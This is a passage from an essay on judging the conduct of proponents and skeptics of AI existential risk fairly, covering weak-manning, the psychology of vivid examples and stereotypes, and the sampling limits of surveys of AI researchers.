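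Another commenter was unsure how much space such criticisms deserved, and wanted to put the best considerations on every side ahead of famous critics. Someone replied, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also defended proponents in the forum exchange about MIRI. He agreed that the criticisms were "pretty unreasonable" but said they were representative of the discourse. He added that LeCun was influential and an AI expert, "so he's not cherry-picked".

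LeCun is too well known for criticism of him to count as nutpicking. It could still be weak-manning, because a famous person can argue for a view poorly, and even the person who defended including LeCun thought he did. His expertise is only slight evidence that he argues well, since great researchers can also be careless, especially in tweets.

But the reply's second argument is better. A weak man is weak compared with the other people the critic could have chosen, so if skeptics had no one better than LeCun, a course that used him was giving its students the best opposition available. As evidence that good criticism was scarce, the commenter quoted a footnote by the physicist Michael Nielsen, summarizing it as saying that LeCun was one of the top three critics.

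Nielsen (2023) makes a milder claim in the footnote to *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He lists four books that argue for extraordinary risks from AI, then says he is "somewhat surprised" not to have found a work of similar depth arguing that the risks are mostly of ordinary kinds that humanity knows how to handle. He says the rebuttals he found often amounted to ridicule. He then names three pieces he calls brief but stimulating, including one by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, but he doesn't rank them or say they are the best. He also gives an innocent reason for the gap, which is that "the sky is not falling" is not an obvious subject for a book.

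In the body of the essay, Nielsen writes that the current arguments on both sides "aren't very good". He first blamed the people making them, but later blamed the difficulty of the problem. For instance, the most convincing argument for the danger would be a detailed recipe for destroying humanity, which nobody should publish, so proponents keep their scenarios vague and critics dismiss the vague versions. The LessWrong comment repeated only his criticism of the skeptics' side. A novice could discover this omission by opening the essay, but the next reply in the thread didn't point it out and began by agreeing completely about the state of the discourse.

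Nielsen had spent several months reading and talking to people, so his surprise is still some evidence that careful skeptical work was scarce. But he was only one person, and he was looking for a book-length treatment of a particular thesis. Anyone who wanted a scholarly skeptic for a syllabus could already have used the 2022 paper by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon.

### What later skeptical work changed

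In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of more than 15,000 words. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but took time to spread. Their thesis is close to the one Nielsen had looked for. The essay is not yet a book, but they say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they plan to publish one in 2027.

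Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, describes a cult that uses AI to design a virus, and has unnamed skeptics raise one objection after another. The strongest skeptic says that humanity will control the equipment for making viruses, screen genetic sequences, bring in the police and generally respond to problems as they arise. These skeptics are hollow men in form, but the use was fair because Nielsen was testing his own scenario and gave the strongest skeptic a position that real people defended at length in an essay published the next day.

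Proponents answered the new essay in more detail than tweets usually get. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argues against six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses and quotes them at length, so readers can check its paraphrases against the originals. Before one quotation, it says they think people will be so concerned about safety that they may not be willing to use AI for decades. The quoted passage makes a narrower prediction, that adoption will be slow in "high-consequence tasks". The reply does address this restriction afterward, when it considers whether its own counterexamples, such as doctors consulting ChatGPT, might not be safety-critical.

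In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues wrote an article with three proponents, including Kokotajlo. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan et al., 2025) sets out eleven points on which the two sides agreed. The researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views, which left little room for either side to straw-man the other. They agreed, for example, that AI alignment is unsolved, and that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within the next decade.

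So whether it is fair to use LeCun as the main skeptic on a syllabus depends on the date. In 2023 an instructor could say, with some justification, that little better was available, and the 2025 essay does not make that choice unfair in retrospect. An instructor who relied on his tweets today would be choosing a weak man, although she could still assign them to show students what an influential scientist thinks.

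Ribeiro (2008), in *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?*, considers whether professors commit the selection form in ordinary teaching. They probably do sometimes, because a course has room for only a few authors and students will assume that these are the best ones. Explaining on the syllabus why each author was chosen would remove most of the problem. For example, it could say that LeCun is included for his influence, and Narayanan and Kapoor for their detailed arguments.

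### The influence defense

The appeal to LeCun's importance is an example of a defense that critics on both sides use when someone accuses them of picking an easy target. Written out, with the conclusion that people often want to reach, it goes like this:

1. This person influences what many people believe or do about AI risk.
2. An influential person's mistakes do more damage than an obscure person's.
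3. So it is fair to criticize this person's mistakes, even if others on the same side argue better.
4. So these mistakes count against the whole side.

The first premise needs evidence of influence beyond fame, because reporters may constantly quote someone who changes nobody's mind. A legislator who cites that person as a reason for a vote would be better evidence than press coverage, as would colleagues who say that person convinced them.

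The second premise is usually right. If a blogger with 200 readers makes ten mistakes and an executive with two million readers makes one, readers see the blogger's mistakes at most 2,000 times in total and the executive's mistake up to two million times.

The third step follows from the first two, as long as the critic focuses on the mistakes that were influential. If senators relied on an investor's testimony, the critic should examine that testimony. Their reliance on it doesn't justify searching his old tweets for the silliest one.

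The fourth step doesn't follow. Suppose a camp has 100 members, of whom 99 get 1% of their claims about opponents wrong and one famous member gets 20% wrong. Each member makes the same number of claims, but half of what people read from the camp is by the famous member. The average error rate among members is 1.19%, while the error rate among the claims people read is 10.5%. Someone worried about what the public is learning should use the 10.5% figure, but a comparison of the camps' conduct should use 1.19%.

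A critic can therefore hold a person responsible for an effect on policy without judging his camp. Suppose the investor told the senators that no serious scientist is worried about AI, and a senator repeated this while voting down a bill. The critic can fairly say that the investor misled the Senate. If the bill would have failed anyway, he did less damage, but that doesn't excuse the falsehood. The critic could likewise blame a campaigner who got a different bill passed by misquoting a survey. Neither case shows how other skeptics or proponents testify.

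LeCun's influence on newspaper readers does not show how other skeptics argue. Showing that would require evidence that they had picked up his habits, as with the complaint about MIRI.

The same goes for extreme exponents. A critic who thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky is overconfident about extinction can fairly say so without first finding a more moderate proponent to criticize, as long as she doesn't attribute his confidence to proponents in general.

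### Whether a camp answers for its members

A critic who cannot show that Ruth's columnist is typical of skeptics can still fairly criticize any other skeptics who promoted the columnist, or who knew about the misquotations and said nothing. This would be bad conduct of their own, so the critic would not have to infer it from hers. The critic would need separate evidence for each claim about promotion, knowledge or silence.

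Promotion is the easiest to establish. Suppose an institute hires the columnist a month after a newspaper published a list of her misquotations. The people who hired her knew her record, or should have, so the decision reflects on them, and much less on a skeptic at another institute who had no say. The same applies to praising her or inviting her to speak. The dates matter because someone who recommended her before anyone had noticed the misquotations may have been unlucky.

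Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose members of a camp who disapprove of a lapse object in public only 5% of the time, since most have other things to do, and members who don't mind it never object. One member's silence is then almost no evidence of approval, because 95% of those who disapprove are silent too. If 50 members knew about the lapse and all disapproved, the chance that none would object is 0.95^50, or about 8%. So the silence of a whole group can be decent evidence that many of its members didn't mind. But this calculation assumes that members decide independently, and people often keep quiet because they expect someone else to speak. They may also have complained in private.

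Corrections are better evidence than silence because an observer can find and read them. The first commenter in the course thread mostly agreed with the instructor but still complained about one-sided readings, which is a small example of proponents correcting each other. Neither that complaint nor the lack of a correction to the summary of Nielsen's essay in the next reply shows much by itself about proponents in general.

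The Non Sequitur's *Nut Picking* quotes a newspaper column that makes this kind of argument in defense of the Tea Party, an American conservative movement. The column says that activists root out their extremists "in most cases", and gives two examples: a man they threw out of a rally over a racist sign, and a spokesman who lost his position after writing a racist parody. These cases show that the movement sometimes acted against its extremists, although someone had first made the second man a spokesman. Showing that it did so in most cases would require knowing how many extremists stayed.

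For AI risk, an observer could list the serious lapses that each side's members demonstrably knew about and calculate the share that someone on the same side corrected. If proponents corrected 8 of 20 and skeptics 4 of 20, this would be some evidence that proponents police themselves better. But part of the difference would come from opportunity if the proponents all read the same forum, where a correction takes two minutes and the person concerned will see it, while the skeptics work in different fields and rarely read each other.

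That is also why loosely connected people bear less responsibility for each other. We can reasonably expect a person to correct someone else's lapse when she knows about it, is likely to be heard, and has helped give him his standing. Colleagues at one organization often meet all three conditions, as do people who write a paper together. Signatories of a letter are answerable for what it says. A robotics professor who doubts that AI will cause extinction may never have heard of Ruth's columnist, and she cannot remove the columnist from a camp that consists of everyone who rejects a claim.

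The Non Sequitur's *Behind every weak argument there's a strong one* takes a harder line. It says that a critic who attacks a clearly identified part of a large, mixed group and draws no conclusions about the rest is not weak-manning, which seems right. The post then considers the complaint that readers will blame the other members anyway for failing to distance themselves. It replies, perhaps partly in jest, that this may be the point, since that blame ought to discourage people from keeping bad company.

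This has some force for a club or a party, because members can leave. But the post also says that the group's name is applied to members whether they like it or not, and then they have little control over who else is in the group. A skeptic who stops appearing on stage with a dishonest ally is still a skeptic unless she changes her mind about AI, and the ally's dishonesty is a poor reason to do that. The same is true of a proponent embarrassed by a campaigner.

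Leaders bear more responsibility than followers for their side's conduct. A reader of Caplan's post argued that ordinary members won't listen to the other side but will listen to a credible authority on their own, so leaders have an obligation to correct them. If a proponent with 100,000 followers sees them spreading an invented quotation from LeCun, she can do more to correct it than LeCun can. Caplan doubted that this happens much. He thought leadership was largely a popularity contest, and that few people win one by pedantically explaining what is wrong with their own side's favorite beliefs. If he is right, observers will often find that leaders failed to correct their followers, and can hold those leaders responsible. But they should check whether the other camp's leaders do any better before counting this against one camp in particular.

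### Choosing only the best exponents

An observer who is anxious to be fair may overcorrect by making people's arguments stronger than they were, or by looking only at the people who argued best.

*Don't Feed The Trolls* gives four rough signs that improving someone's argument is a mistake:

- the argument clearly won't be relevant or successful even after the repair;
- the repair will take more time than there is, while more important issues are waiting;
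- it will encourage the speaker to produce more bad arguments;
- it will make the speaker's earlier critics look as though they had attacked a straw man.

The last of these matters most for judging conduct. In Aikin and Casey's example, the congressman Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and the interviewer Lesley Stahl correctly pointed out that he had. A blogger defended Cantor by arguing that Reagan's tax cuts were larger than his increases, and accused Stahl of dishonesty, even though she had responded to the claim Cantor actually made.

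Suppose a campaigner says that AI will kill everyone by 2030, and a defender explains that she only meant the risk deserves attention. Critics who objected to the date will then seem to have been unfair to her. An observer who accepts the explanation will overlook a real lapse by the campaigner and record an imaginary one by the critics. People sometimes express themselves badly, so the campaigner should be able to clarify what she meant. But the clarification should come from her, and if it changes her position, the observer should record the change.

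Judging a camp only by its best members can flatter it as much as improving its arguments would. Suppose that 90 of 100 proponents score 4 out of 10 for conduct and the other 10 score 9, while 60 of 100 skeptics score 7 and the other 40 score 8. The proponents average 4.5 and the skeptics 7.4, but an observer who compares the best three people on each side will put the proponents ahead, by 9 to 8. If the two camps' scores were swapped, she would wrongly put the skeptics ahead.

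The method also favors larger camps. If one person in a hundred is outstandingly careful, a camp of 1,000 will almost certainly include one, while a camp of 100 has a 37% chance of having none. In that case, the larger camp would have a better champion even though its ordinary members were no more careful.

Someone who judged both sides by the joint article of November 2025 would think well of both, because its authors described their disagreements calmly and let their opponents edit the description. But Carlini brought them together after talking with them at conferences and elsewhere, and all of them were willing to negotiate wording with people they disagreed with. The article doesn't include proponents and skeptics who would have refused to take part.

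## How a few vivid members shape the picture of a group

Ruth could print a warning above her list of misquotations, saying that the columnist is unusual and that most skeptics quote people accurately. The warning would make the list fairer, but it may do little to stop readers from thinking worse of skeptics, because people tend to generalize from an example even when they know it is unusual.

### Examples that readers know to be unusual

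The psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett published the classic experiment on this in 1980. According to Tow Center's *Examples Trump Statistics*, more than a hundred people read a magazine article about a real woman in New York who had spent 13 years on welfare. It portrayed her as friendly but irresponsible, eating expensive cuts of meat when the check arrived and borrowing money before the next one. Some readers also saw true statistics showing that recipients of about her age spent an average of two years on welfare and that 90% left within four. Others saw invented statistics with an average of 15 years, which made her look ordinary. Everyone then answered questions about welfare recipients in general, such as how hard they work to improve their situations.

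Both groups thought worse of welfare recipients than people who had not read the story did, and the two groups did not differ meaningfully. The order of the statistics and the story did not matter. Readers could remember the figures when quizzed, but the figures had not affected their opinions.

These readers may have been more reasonable than they seem. The statistics showed that the woman was unusual in how long she stayed on welfare, but the questions were about things like effort, in which she could still have been typical. The experiment also had so few readers that it could have missed a small adjustment. But Tow Center describes another study in which the stories contained no useful information. Participants imagined that they had chest pain and chose between bypass surgery, with a 75% cure rate, and balloon angioplasty, with a 50% cure rate. They chose surgery twice as often when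 the accompanying stories about patients favored it.

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, argued that most people have a rough grasp of statistics and use it when thinking about dice, exams and sports, where they can see that chance plays a part and that each result is one of many possible ones. They use it much less when thinking about other people's behavior. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested to the researchers that we expect a short meeting with someone to show us the whole person in miniature, when it gives us only a sample of what they do. One of the researchers had long believed that reports of English rain were greatly exaggerated, because he once spent ten days in London and it drizzled only twice.

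Someone who watches a skeptic on television for ten minutes can overgeneralize twice, first by assuming that he usually argues that way and then by assuming that other skeptics argue as he does.

### Extreme people in memory

Memory also distorts the picture of a group. In a 1978 study, Rothbart and colleagues compared how well people remembered individuals with extreme physical or social characteristics and equal numbers of less extreme individuals. According to Nisbett and Kunda's summary in *Perception of Social Distributions* (1985), the extreme individuals came to mind more easily, so people thought there had been more of them. A reader who has come across five viciously rude skeptics and five slightly impatient ones may later recall the rude ones as the larger group, even if the media showed her a fair sample.

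Nisbett and Kunda also tested how well people know a group they belong to. They asked University of Michigan students how often they did things like going to parties and how they felt about topics such as Ronald Reagan's presidency. Another 98 students guessed how 100 of their fellow students would answer. The guesses exaggerated the spread of behavior by 13% and of attitudes by 9%, as one would expect if extreme people are overrepresented in memory.

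Nisbett and Kunda were impressed by the students' overall accuracy, but they judged it by a modest standard. A typical student's guess about the group average was about as accurate as the average of two randomly chosen students for behaviors, and three or four for attitudes. If AI researchers know their colleagues about as well as these students knew each other, an insider's impression of how her own camp behaves is roughly as informative as a careful check of two randomly chosen members. That provides some information, but two people per camp are too few for a reliable comparison.

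### How a rare type becomes the stereotype

Some people come to mind because they are distinctive of their group, even if they are not extreme. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2015), in *Stereotypes*, built a mathematical model of this, based on earlier work by Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In the model, a type of person t comes to mind for a group G according to the ratio

share of t in G / share of t in the comparison group.

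One example is the idea that people in Florida are old. In the 2010 census, 17.4% of Floridians were 65 or over, compared with 13.1% of all Americans, a ratio of about 1.33. None of the other three age groups had a ratio that high, so the elderly come to mind first. But the largest group was people aged 20 to 44, who made up 31.7% of Floridians.

The table applies the same ratio to two invented camps.

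| Type | Share of skeptics | Share of proponents | Ratio for skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Academics | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| Everyone else | 30% | 49% | 0.61 |

The first skeptic to come to mind is an investor, although a randomly chosen skeptic is six times as likely to be an academic.

The more an observer relies on what comes to mind, the more this distorts her beliefs. In one version of the model, she multiplies each type's true share by its ratio raised to a power θ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If θ is 0, she gets the shares right. If θ is 0.5, she overestimates the share of skeptics who are investors, putting it at 26%, but still knows that academics are the largest group. If θ is 1, she thinks that 53% are investors.

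Misjudging who the skeptics are can lead an observer to misjudge their conduct. Suppose investors on both sides score 4 out of 10 and everyone else scores 7. The true averages are then 6.7 for skeptics and 6.97 for proponents, a gap of 0.27 points. An observer with θ equal to 1 would put skeptics at about 5.4 and proponents at about 7.0, a gap of about 1.6 points, even if she judged every type of person correctly.

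Bordalo and colleagues say that stereotypes of this kind often contain a "kernel of truth". If the two invented camps are the same size, ten of every eleven investors in the dispute are skeptics, so one can reasonably guess that an investor is a skeptic, but it is a mistake to guess from this that a skeptic is an investor.

The stereotype of the same skeptics also changes with the group they are compared with. Suppose that 1% of the general public are investors and 1% are academics. Investors are then 10 times as common among skeptics as among the public, and academics are 60 times as common, so an observer who had never thought about proponents would picture a skeptic as a professor.

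In an earlier draft of the paper, Bordalo and colleagues describe an experiment that changed only the comparison group. The 301 participants looked for 15 seconds at a picture of 25 cartoon girls next to 25 cartoon boys. In one version, 13 girls wore purple T-shirts and 12 wore green. Some participants saw boys with the same colors in the same numbers. Others saw boys with blue shirts in place of the green ones, so only girls wore green. In the first condition, 35% of answers wrongly gave the less common color as a group's most common one, compared with 46% in the second.

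This is good evidence that the comparison group matters, but 12 shirts are easy to confuse with 13, and the effect was not huge. The result does not show that people would mistake a tenth of a group for most of it. Surveys of political beliefs are closer to the AI dispute. Bordalo and colleagues found in two sets of American data that people exaggerated the real differences between Democrats and Republicans and gave too much weight to the positions that most distinguished the two parties.

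### Opponents who all seem alike

People also tend to see an opposing group as more uniform than their own, which psychologists call the out-group homogeneity effect. This makes a single bad example more damaging, because the more alike a group's members are, the more reasonable it is to generalize from one of them.

Nisbett and colleagues showed that ordinary people understand this principle. They asked 46 students to imagine exploring an island and finding 1, 3 or 20 examples of various things. Students who heard that one sample of a rare element, "floridium", conducted electricity most often guessed that 100% of floridium would. They were much more cautious about body weight. Even students who heard about 20 obese men from one tribe gave a lower estimate for the share of the tribe's men who were obese than others gave for the share of floridium that conducts after one sample. The students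 explained that they expected an element to be uniform and people's weights to vary.

The students reasoned well because their beliefs about variation were roughly right. Someone with the wrong beliefs can follow the same principle and end up with a prejudice. Suppose a proponent is sure that half of proponents are careless, and thinks it equally likely that all skeptics are careless or that none are. Before she checks anyone, she gives a random member of either camp a 50% chance of being careless. She then checks one person from each camp and finds both careless. Her estimate stays at 50% for proponents but rises to 100% for skeptics. A skeptic with the opposite beliefs would conclude from the same two people that all proponents are careless, and would keep his estimate for skeptics at 50%.

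Few people have beliefs as stark as that, and not everyone sees the other side as uniform. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, implied that skeptics were a disunified gaggle, less alike than proponents. An observer who shares his view should be more hesitant to generalize from one skeptic than from one proponent.

### What insiders get wrong about their own side

One remedy is to ask insiders, who have met many members of their camp and don't depend on television for their impressions. In 2024 AE Studio, a technology company that also works on AI alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents rated how much they agreed with various statements, then how much they thought the alignment community as a whole agreed. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) compares the two sets of answers.

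The respondents misjudged their colleagues' views on several important points. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they predicted that the community did. They also predicted that the community would see alignment research as incompatible with advancing AI's capabilities, but most respondents thought the two were compatible. They overestimated by a factor of about 2.5 how much their colleagues valued high intelligence, and underestimated how much their colleagues valued traits like a strong work ethic. The predictions were about what colleagues believed in 2024, so the rapid progress since then does not make them more accurate.

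But they predicted the community's research priorities well. They knew that interpretability and evaluations of AI models were the most popular directions, and that theoretical work was among the least popular.

Berg and colleagues describe the mistakes as a false consensus effect, the tendency to think that other people share one's views more than they do. The label doesn't fit very well, because on these questions respondents thought the community differed from them. Psychologists usually use the term pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group wrongly believe that the others disagree with them. The averages don't rule out some false consensus, since the respondents who expected AI soonest may also have been the most likely to think that everyone else expected it soon.

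Vivid members could explain this pattern. A researcher who expects AI within five years and thinks nobody should touch capabilities is distinctive of the alignment community, so the model of Bordalo and colleagues would predict that such people come to mind too easily. Some respondents also complained that a few thought leaders had too much influence. Colleagues' research priorities, by contrast, are visible in what they publish and whom they hire. The survey did not test this explanation, and there may be a more mundane one.

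Berg and colleagues recruited almost all of their respondents through a post on LessWrong, and they scored respondents' predictions of the community's views against the respondents' own views. Suppose that 60% of all alignment researchers expected general AI within five years, but only 40% of respondents did. A respondent who correctly said that most of the community expected it would be scored as wrong. The survey is therefore better evidence that insiders misjudge the people who answer such surveys than that they misjudge the whole field. It also concerns opinions, and insiders might be better or worse at judging how carefully their colleagues quote people.

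### Whether it helps to explain how a sample was chosen

People who ignore that an example is unusual might still respond to an explanation of how someone found it. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) tested this in four experiments in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*. In the first, 100 students imagined being scientists on an unexplored island, looking for animals with "plaxium blood". They all saw the same 20 small birds, all with plaxium blood. Some students heard that the team had time to sample only small birds. Others heard that the team had screened animals for plaxium blood and kept only those that had it. The students then judged whether other animals, from a sparrow to a lizard, would have it too.

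They should have answered differently, even though they had seen the same birds. If the team sampled only small birds, it could not have found lizards, so their absence from the sample is not evidence about lizards. If the team screened all kinds of animals and kept those with plaxium blood, the absence of lizards is evidence that they lack it. For example, if half of the animals with plaxium blood were not small birds, the chance of drawing 20 small birds in a row would be (1/2)^20, or about one in a million.

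In all four experiments, people who heard about the screening were less willing to extend the property to other animals. Some students in the first experiment also saw five other animals without plaxium blood. As Hayes and colleagues had predicted, this reduced the effect of the sampling rule, because these students had direct evidence about other animals and less need to infer anything from their absence.

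If an observer picks 20 skeptics from a list and finds that all of them have misquoted someone, she has evidence that misquotation is common among skeptics. She has no such evidence if she finds the 20 by searching for misquotations by skeptics, because that search could never have turned up a skeptic who quotes people accurately.

Disclosing the search may not solve the problem. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people five very successful companies, including Facebook and Spotify. Each company had one founder who had graduated from college and another who had dropped out. Some participants saw only the graduates' names, and others saw only the dropouts' names. Participants then bet on whether an unnamed graduate or an unnamed dropout was more likely to have founded a billion-dollar company. They received a $1 bonus if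 the founder they chose had done so.

The analysis included only the 1,317 people who had correctly answered questions about the setup. Those who had seen examples acknowledged that the researchers had chosen only founders who were graduates or, in the other group, only dropouts. Even so, 87% of those who had seen graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32% of those who had seen dropouts and 47% of those who had seen no examples.

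When people must choose between two options, a small change of opinion can look large, because a slight shift is enough to make someone who is almost undecided switch. But most participants said they were at least fairly confident. Many also came up with reasons for their bets, such as that graduating takes persistence or that dropouts are more creative. People who had seen only careless skeptics could presumably explain just as easily why skepticism attracts careless people.

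*The least likely of times* reports more encouraging results about people's own memories. In three studies, some participants recalled an instance of an event and others recalled an atypical instance. The two groups' memories were equally atypical, but only participants who had not been thinking of their memory as atypical went on to make extreme forecasts of how they would feel about future events.

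One possible explanation for these mixed results is that people can discount an example when they have something to replace it with. People who recall an unusual experience usually have more ordinary ones to fall back on, and the students on the imaginary island could work out what the sampling rule implied. The participants who bet on founders knew that the examples were biased, but had little idea what an unbiased set would look like. The welfare experiment fits this explanation less well because its readers did get a statistic, although the statistic was about time on welfare and the questions were about people's character. The experiments also differ in many other ways, and none of them tested people who had already taken a side in a dispute about AI.

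If the explanation is right, Ruth's warning should describe the other skeptics and not just call the columnist unusual. She could say that she checked 20 skeptics from a list and that 17 quoted their opponents accurately, then show a few of those quotations next to the columnist's. Readers would probably still remember the columnist best.

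## What existing surveys, panels and debates sample

Ruth's better warning depends on checking 20 skeptics from a list, which is a lot of work. Researchers have surveyed thousands of people who study AI, had the two sides debate on stage and take part in a forecasting panel, and analyzed hundreds of podcast interviews. These projects reached far more people than Ruth could, but none of them scored epistemic conduct. They measured beliefs, worries, persuasion, the structure of arguments, expertise or accuracy, so inferring how a camp behaves from their results takes some care.

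### Surveys of AI researchers

Three surveys of AI researchers show how much the results depend on who is invited and what they are asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, by Severin Field, describes a small survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes a much larger one that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2023. It produced the often-quoted median estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. *What are AI researchers worried about?*, by O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), reports the largest of the three, from the summer of 2024.

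| | Field | Grace and colleagues | O’Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of names | Mostly authors at one conference, plus about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and fellows of a safety program | Authors at five leading conferences and one journal | Authors of AI papers posted to an online repository from January 2020 to February 2024 |
| People invited | 1,090 | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
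| Answers analyzed | 111 | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Main question about risk | How far do you agree with these nine statements? | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |

None of these surveys selected people for being famous campaigners, columnists or investors. Using them to compare the camps would leave out about half of the people Ruth and Marek judged.

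Field sorted his respondents by profession, but his safety researchers are a weak sample of proponents because there were apparently only seven or eight of them, and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. The percentages he gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, including eight safety researchers, while all nine of the average scores he gives for safety researchers fit a group of seven. (Their average of 1.29 on one statement, for example, is 9 divided by 7.) If one of seven people moved from one end of the five-point scale to the other, the average would change by 0.57 points. The fellowship also funded the survey and employed Field as a fellow. People who train together may pick up the same habits, so seven of them are weaker evidence about a whole field than seven strangers would be.

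Field measured how familiar people were with certain terms and how far they agreed with statements about AI. Familiarity seems relevant to epistemic conduct, since someone who has never read her opponents will probably describe them badly, but it was only weakly linked to skepticism. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Knowing this term had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so either one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

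People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the survey, 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation would emerge in advanced AI, although 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the research. But the causation could easily run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Field also had respondents read short passages, most about the dangers of advanced technology, and their views hardly changed.

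In the survey results, 37% of the experts knew at least a little about instrumental convergence, including 21% who knew it well or fairly well. The abstract says that just 21% had heard of it, so quoting only the abstract makes the experts look more ignorant than they were.

AI Impacts tried harder to get a fair sample. It wrote to every author it could reach, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 15% of those invited took the survey, and about 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so very few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, which is the best evidence that worried researchers did not produce the 5% figure.

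Some prominent researchers did stay away. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because many of them seemed to him to take a doomer's perspective. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had a more mundane reason. She generally doesn't answer strangers who email to ask her to do more work. (She is easy to confuse with Melanie Mitchell, the skeptic who debated Yoshua Bengio in 2023.)

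Refusals like Dietterich's would have to be common to change the main result. Going by a tiny informal poll, AI Impacts thought about 10% of nonrespondents (8.5% of everyone invited) might have stayed away because of their opinions, though it considered this unlikely. On one question, 58% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. If everyone who stayed away because of their opinions would have put it below 5%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the figure among everyone invited would have been about 53%, and the median would still have been at least 5%.

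Margaret Mitchell suspected that junior people were more likely to reply to the AI Impacts survey because they get less email. She may be right, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were. Her other objection, that AI Impacts left out the main AI ethics conferences, matters more for comparing proponents and skeptics, because ethics scholars are one of the main types of skeptic. An observer who used the survey's conference list as a sampling frame would get many machine learning researchers and hardly any people like Meredith Whittaker.

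One of the survey's questions did touch on how other people reason. Of 671 respondents, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. The question did not say whose concerns it meant, so a skeptic who quoted this as the profession's verdict on proponents would be reading too much into it. Grace and colleagues thought the answers might reflect a low opinion of the general public's understanding. Many respondents were also worried themselves. If 55% thought that misunderstanding was largely to blame and 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, at least 13% must have done both.

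These answers are now mostly of historical interest, because they date from October 2023 and AI has improved greatly since then. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said a year later that the results were coming soon.

### Why 3% and 5% do not conflict

In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and lost jobs (7%) were each named more often. O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks and conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology.

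But a person can name only one top worry. Suppose 100 researchers all think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 90% chance of flooding the internet with misinformation. They might all name misinformation, and none would name extinction, even though their median estimate of its probability would be 5%. If few researchers name extinction, that is some evidence that they don't give it priority, but it doesn't show how many think the risk is small. Another 4% named alignment and control, which O'Donovan and colleagues counted separately, and some of those people may well have had extinction in mind.

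The two teams have also criticized each other's work, which is better evidence about their conduct than their totals are. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote that the framing of the AI Impacts survey does not allow for alternative framings of risk or concern. This is a fair description of the survey's question about extinction but not of the whole survey, as a novice can discover by reading further. Grace and colleagues also asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, and 86% thought that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

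AI Impacts wrote in 2025 that its rivals' choice of people to survey was not transparent. The 2026 version of the rivals' paper lists the subject categories and dates they searched and says that they drew invitees at random, but AI Impacts was writing about an earlier version, which may have explained less. AI Impacts put the rivals' response rate at 4%, while the rivals put it at 7.6%. Both figures are correct, because the first counts the 4,260 answers the rivals analyzed and the second counts the 7,595 surveys that people started.

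So an observer can find one overbroad criticism on one side and perhaps one on the other, which is a little evidence of how two teams treat each other's work. It would be a stretch to count AI Impacts as proponents and O'Donovan and colleagues as skeptics and conclude that the two camps are equally at fault, especially since Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts survey, has written at length about the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

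### A summit of people who work on the risk

A survey from February 2026 covers a much narrower group. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders working on existential risk, and 59 of that year's attendees agreed to share their survey answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave at least 70%.

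The question did not mention AI, so these figures are not quite estimates of AI risk. One respondent was mostly thinking of disasters that might follow from new technology, such as nuclear war after civilization collapses. Others pointed out that people could lose power permanently without the future being bad. Almost all the respondents were presumably proponents, but an observer could not tell from an answer of 25% exactly what the respondent feared.

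When the organizers published the results, a commenter called Jan, apparently the alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, complained of an echo chamber. He said the organizers had invited people partly because they agreed with one cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the cluster's central figures, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in the field believe. He guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

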